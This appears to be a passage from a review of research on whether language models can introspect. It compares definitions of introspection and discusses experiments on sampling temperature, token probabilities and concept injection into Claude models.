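Subias and colleagues cite studies in which monkeys with an impaired region of the prefrontal cortex behaved as if they didn't know something that they did know. This suggests that the monkeys' judgements about their memory depend on a process separate from the memory itself. Removing entropy neurons from a language model similarly changes its confidence while mostly leaving its top answer unchanged, but these neurons act directly on the output probabilities. A closer equivalent would be a component whose removal made the model's judgements about its answers worse without changing the answers or their probabilities.

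### Accounts of introspection

Introspection is usually understood as a way of learning about one's own current states, so it is narrower than self-knowledge. People can know without introspecting that they are bad at chemistry, for example from old exam results. Kammerer and Frankish, whom Comșa and Shanahan quote, define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. This definition includes both the use and self-representation conditions, so token probabilities alone don't satisfy it.

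Comșa and Shanahan propose a less demanding definition: a model's statement about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the statement. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem and describe its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which they attribute to imitation of human writers. They then asked the model to write a sentence about elephants and judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. In their examples it judged correctly. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the style of the sentence and the model reasoned from the style.

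They suggest that a model could report its uncertainty in a similar way, by generating several answers and measuring how much the answers agree. Such a report would meet their definition, but a token probability wouldn't, because it is the internal state that the report would describe, not a statement about that state.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider this definition too weak. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but the person hasn't introspected. They instead require a model to learn about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

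They tested the temperature example on two GPT models and two Gemini models. Whatever the actual setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models given the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than chance.

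This stricter definition would also exclude a model that measures the agreement between its own sampled answers, since an outsider could sample and compare them just as easily. Token probabilities fail the definition more clearly, because anyone who runs an open model can read the exact probabilities from a single pass through the network, while the model has at best an indirect signal of them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour. By contrast, an outsider has better access to a model's token probabilities than the model does. A company can hide the probabilities from its users, but that doesn't give the model any more access to them.

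The earlier study of grammar by Song and colleagues suggests that even a model's correct answers may not come from its token probabilities. The models usually chose the right sentence whether the researchers compared probabilities or asked directly, but the two methods agreed only weakly beyond chance (kappa about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked. Models may therefore use partly different knowledge to write sentences and to answer questions about them. If the same is true of factual questions, a well-calibrated readout would be a poor guide to what the model can report about its own confidence.

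*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four requirements for introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The state's influence on the description must not pass through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must internally represent the state as one of its own, such as "a thought about love", before or while describing it.

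Lindsey explains the last requirement with an example. Suppose a researcher stimulates neurons that make a model more likely to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to start, and continue with "love" because of the stimulation. The statement is accurate, but the model recognised nothing about itself before writing the word. Similarly, a high probability on "Canberra" makes a model write "Canberra" without requiring it to represent its own confidence.

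To make such shortcuts less likely, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's internal state and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model had to answer "yes" based on the unusual state before it named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says the experiments provide only indirect evidence for the last requirement.

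Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on whether a model can recognise an answer as its own, which Kadavath and colleagues said models have no explicit way to do. Lindsey replaced a model's reply to a sentence with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said that it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word. Injecting it after the reply had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to draw on its earlier internal state, at least sometimes, when it judges whether it meant to say something. The experiment tested intention rather than confidence, but a model that could also consult its earlier uncertainty in this way would come much closer to self-representation.

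A model may not need introspection to know its limits. Lindsey describes earlier work on how a model distinguishes people and things it knows about from those it doesn't. The mechanism for this seemed to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about them. Such a model could correctly say it doesn't know someone without examining the state that would produce its answer. P(IK) might work the same way, which would make it a form of self-knowledge without introspection.

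Researchers still dispute whether any language model has privileged access to its own states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found some overlap between the parts of a model used to report injected signals and those used to report naturally occurring ones. This makes it more plausible that experiments like Lindsey's reveal something about ordinary processing. But the paper leaves open whether models have privileged access before extra training. It proposes testing this by training a separate model to predict the first model's responses.
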